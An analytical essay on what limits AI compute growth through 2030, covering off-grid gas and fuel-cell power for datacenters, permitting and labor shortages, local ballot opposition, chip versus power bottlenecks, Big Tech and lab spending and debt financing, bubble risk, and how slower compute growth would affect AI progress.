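The cost of power hardly matters to AI companies. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that a power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computers, while Patel puts the whole data center at about $50 billion. Holbrook et al. say a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year from inference, enough to repay the plant in about 20 days. That is surely a best case, but a tenth of that revenue would still repay it in six months. By Patel's figures, doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50.

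Equipment makers now have binding orders for 75 GW of these plants, including about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter of 2026. Yet only about 3 GW of US computing capacity will run on behind-the-meter power by the end of the year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a site needs more generating capacity than its computers use. Plans for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, for example, include 2.45 GW of generation for 1.3 GW of computers. At that ratio, the 75 GW on order would power about 40 GW of computers, or about 13 times the capacity that will be running on behind-the-meter power at the end of the year.

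Project Jupiter has also faced many of the obstacles between ordering a plant and running it. In the US, a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year generally needs a much longer air-quality review. Even with good emission controls, a gas plant reaches that level at about 260 MW, and gigawatt-scale plants far exceed it. Jupiter's developer split the project into two plants and promised to limit their use. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developer asked for a cap of 248.9 tons.

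State officials decided that nobody could enforce a limit so close to the threshold. The developer lowered the limit to 245 tons, but withdrew the applications in April 2026 after they drew more than 7,000 public comments. It switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons. New Mexico's Supreme Court suspended the permit proceedings anyway in August. That month, the pipeline meant to supply the site missed its contractual start date, and regulators had not yet approved its route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

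Other places are much easier. In Texas, a 560 MW fuel-cell plant received its air permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee, although a permit doesn't show that a project has a customer, money or gas. Texas also lets developers build pipelines within the state without federal approval of the whole route. Many turbines are sold out until after 2030, but developers can use reciprocating engines, similar to those in trucks and ships, instead. Off-grid data centers have now placed large orders with 22 manufacturers of generating equipment, up from 12 a year earlier.

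All of these projects need skilled workers. SemiAnalysis estimates that US data-center construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Assembling electrical and cooling equipment in factories can cut on-site labor by about 63%, which would reduce the shortage but not end it.

Running a plant without the grid is also difficult. AI chips' power draw can change suddenly. At xAI's Colossus 1, it swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, fast enough to wear out turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the swings. Developers have made running off the grid easier by accepting more downtime. Many of Meta's AI data centers aim to run only 99% of the time and have no backup generators.

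### Delays and local opposition

Some headlines in 2026 claimed that half of the US data-center capacity planned for that year had been canceled. SemiAnalysis disputed this in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity is Canceled*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call headlines about delays "often overblown", and the firm says its forecasts, which follow individual buildings, already allow for delays. The firm does acknowledge that delays happen. Patel mentions them at Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and his colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029. Even if the capacity is eventually built, a two-year delay matters a great deal to a forecast that ends in 2030.

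Local opposition could also slow data center construction. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and describes anger over electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These votes apply to individual communities, so at first they will probably move projects elsewhere. Opposition would limit construction nationally if states that now welcome data centers, especially Texas, also turned against them.

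### Power or chips first?

Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips, while Patel expects the reverse. They disagree partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI asked how much power one training run could use, and cautiously assumed that supply would not exceed forecasts by utilities and independent analysts. Patel asks how much computing capacity the world can add in a year, and counts every engine, turbine and fuel cell that companies can buy as a source of power.

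Chips have also become scarcer since 2024. Epoch AI calculated that year that H100 production would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometer capacity, so it saw little reason to worry about wafer supply. Patel now points out that a chip factory takes two to three years to build and a data center less than one. Companies can also choose among many kinds of generator, whereas every EUV machine comes from ASML.

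But Patel's order depends on private power growing very fast. Only about 3 GW of computing capacity will be running on behind-the-meter power at the end of 2026, yet his firm expects annual sales of behind-the-meter equipment for US data centers to pass 50 GW by 2029. If permits, pipelines and labor keep sales far below that, chips will sit unused for lack of electricity before the world runs short of EUV machines, unless their owners can install them abroad.

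## Can investment grow as fast as scaling requires?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centers) of about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 figure above $720 billion, nearly three times the 2024 level.

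Until recently the companies could cover this spending from their own earnings. By the end of October 2026, the five largest spenders were paying out more than their operations brought in (Ehsan, 2026, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*). Free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta. Oracle's turned negative earlier, and the company does not expect it to recover until 2028.

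Bloomberg counts more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments at these three companies plus Amazon and Microsoft. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 breaks this down into about $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases (*3万亿美元AI豪赌*, 2026). Alphabet's share exceeds $1 trillion, almost eight times what it was a year before. But the total is a poor guide to AI spending before 2030, because some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years and the count includes consumer hardware and content licenses.

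### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies like these. Much of the return on the investment therefore depends on what the two can earn. The table combines third-quarter 2026 results from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) with spending plans from *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) and *IPO前的军备竞赛* (龙).

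| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Growth in second quarter | 144% | 18% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Spending plans to 2030 | $448 billion committed | about $750 billion expected, for compute |

The revenues are not strictly comparable. When a cloud partner sells access to their models, Anthropic records the sale as revenue, while OpenAI sometimes records only its share. Anthropic's $448 billion is the part of its $895 billion in commitments that falls due by the end of 2030, and most of the total is for infrastructure.

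Anthropic nearly broke even, with an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but Fortune attributes most of that to an accounting charge on convertible notes. Compute cost $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). About half of the compute spending went on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones.

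Anthropic's $448 billion averages about $105 billion a year. To keep this at 58% of revenue, the company would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year, or 2.7 times its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's revenue would need to grow more. If its $750 billion covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it will spend an average of $150 billion a year on compute, three times its annualized revenue of about $50 billion.

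Some of these obligations are less binding than they appear. For example, either side can cancel Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, worth up to $45 billion, with 90 days' notice.

### Who lends the money

Neither company has to raise all of this itself. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding a build-out that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. The largest piece, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors.

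Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic defaults. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of this protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and will be repaid last. A further $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, and Google is providing similar support for it.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. A larger deal followed in October 2026, when a group including Bank of America and Blackstone agreed to fund a $63 billion chip lease for Anthropic, with Broadcom again covering losses.

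Guarantees like these make each loan safer, but they concentrate risk in companies whose income depends on AI. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic's ability to pay, Broadcom's earnings and the resale value of the chips would probably fall together.

The Information disagrees and calls capital the primary bottleneck. It puts the investment needed by 2030 at nearly $7 trillion, based on a McKinsey demand forecast of 156 GW and a cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. It made this claim while introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies much smaller than Google or Amazon. Borrowers may well find money scarce unless a rich supplier backs them.

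### When the leading labs run out of room

OpenAI and Anthropic can also grow by renting chips that other companies would have used. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, as in an example from Epoch AI's Josh You, a 20% share of the total would grow by a third annually and reach 84% in five years (0.2 × (4/3)^5 ≈ 0.84).

Five years may be an overestimate. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, the pace of recent chip sales, the labs' share grows 1.6-fold a year and passes 80% in three years, at the end of 2028. Google, Meta and others are also competing for the same chips.

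Once that room is gone, the labs can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry does. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually (4/1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, or 8 to 9% of world output. You argues that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

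Capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies has been growing more slowly, at about 70% a year, but even that pace is demanding. From the same starting point, it would bring spending to $2.9 trillion in 2029 and support roughly 2.2-fold annual growth in the computing power added.

### Two forecasts of a slowdown

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that spending would slow for a different reason: larger projects take longer. Because the returns are uncertain, investors would expand in steps and wait to see what each step earned. A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data center one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five.

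Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait, and the delays accumulate. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, or about 2035 allowing for longer waits.

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* extrapolates the cost of a single leading training system. Such a system cost $4 to 5 billion in 2024, and the 2026 system at OpenAI's Abilene site was going to cost $22 to 28 billion, so the cost was growing about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov considers out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

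Once spending stops growing, training compute can grow only through better chips, and Nesov expects computation per dollar to grow about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase in training compute from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years. One reader replied that chip factories would keep expanding and estimated 1.56-fold growth a year, which would shorten the wait to about 17 years. Chipmakers could also cut their profit margins, but that would be a one-time gain.

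So far, spending has accelerated. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, well above the 2.2-fold annual growth rate that Epoch AI had expected to decline. Investors financed Anthropic's five data centers before construction began, rather than waiting for each earlier investment to pay off.

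Growth in spending overstates growth in compute, however, because the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026 and Anthropic has been paying extra for short-term capacity. Renting also lets a company skip the wait for construction, as Anthropic did when it took over all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, in a single deal. As the labs use up the capacity others have built, they will depend more on new factories, which have the longest delays in Epoch AI's analysis. The forecast could therefore still prove right about 2029, even though it was wrong about 2026.

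Nesov's dates have held up better. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the $140 billion system for 2028 would be a little under 3 GW. That looks affordable, since OpenAI forecasts having more than 10 GW in 2027. The $770 billion system would cost more than OpenAI expects to spend by 2030 on all its compute, including compute for serving users. Leasing would spread the cost over several years, but a company would still need far more revenue than OpenAI has now.

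### Is there enough demand?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce and compares this with demand. The supply estimate assumes that 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, all run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters. Computing speed limits how fast the chips read a prompt, and memory speed limits how fast they write the answer, because they have to fetch the model's parameters again for every step. After adjusting the estimate to match 111 real tests, Epoch AI finds that the chips could write 20 billion tokens a second with short prompts but only 500 million with the very long prompts common in coding. This capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year.

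Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold in a year, and an outside estimate suggests similar growth across all providers. Epoch AI estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The upper figure is more than the chips could supply if prompts were very long.

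These measures are all weak. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tokens come from small, cheap models, and falling prices have encouraged use. The Apple figure is a reported spending limit of $300 a day, which many engineers may never reach. Supply has also grown faster than expected for some work. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold, partly because newer chips suit them better. That is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

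Prices are better evidence, because rents for AI chips would not have risen 30% if much capacity had been idle. Anthropic has also cut users' quotas at busy hours. But a shortage at today's prices doesn't prove that customers will pay enough to cover the cost of building more. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that usage limits are most common on subscriptions because a provider that charges a flat monthly fee can lose money on its heaviest users.

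### The case that this is a bubble

The strongest reason to suspect a bubble is that costs are fixed while income is uncertain. Anthropic warns in its filing that customers pay mainly for what they use and that long-term contracts do not cover much of its revenue, but its own payments for compute stretch years ahead. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, says that tiny changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes within one or two years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). A company that buys too little compute has to turn customers away, and one that buys far too much can go bankrupt.

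Profits at the big technology companies also don't yet reflect all they have spent. Accounting rules spread the price of a chip over the years its owner expects to use it, so Lair (2026) argues in *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI* that most of the spending has yet to be deducted from profits. If the industry spends $1 trillion a year on equipment that lasts five years, its recorded costs will eventually reach $1 trillion a year. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $108 billion.

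Investors' worries about spending helped reduce the value of the Nasdaq 100 by $1 trillion in October, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The same month, OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, which was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

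The main reply is that revenue is growing very fast. Josh You and Lynette Bye calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Even Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth of 47% would multiply its revenue by 4.7 if sustained for a year. The cloud companies are earning more too. Alphabet's cloud revenue was up 82% in July, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026).

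If the two labs' combined revenue grew 3.5-fold a year from August 2026, it would reach $1 trillion in a little under two years. If it only doubled each year, it would take more than three years. The labs don't have to cover the full cost of these data centers, since advertising and other cloud customers also use them. But lenders are betting on at least two more years of growth that hardly any company of this size has ever managed. A single bad year could stop new borrowing, even if AI eventually became very profitable.

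### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

If a lab's compute grew more slowly, the lab could keep enlarging its biggest training runs for a while by taking chips from other work. In 2025 Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold annual growth in those runs for another year or two. But the lab would have fewer chips for the experiments researchers use to find better algorithms, so algorithmic progress would eventually slow too.

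One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, AI progress will not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. The same reader guesses, with low confidence, that even if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because they would learn to use what they had more efficiently.

Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year and algorithms have improved about threefold, which together is like having 15 times more compute each year. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, Nesov's figure, the same gain would take almost two years. If algorithmic progress also halved, it would take about three. This rough estimate assumes that gains from compute and algorithms multiply, and it ignores any help from AI in doing the research.

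Epoch AI's You also sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because companies can keep adding chips without increasing their annual spending. Suppose chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year through 2027 and spending then stays flat, while chips continue to become 30% more cost-effective each year. If the old chips kept running, the world's AI computing power would still quadruple between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030.
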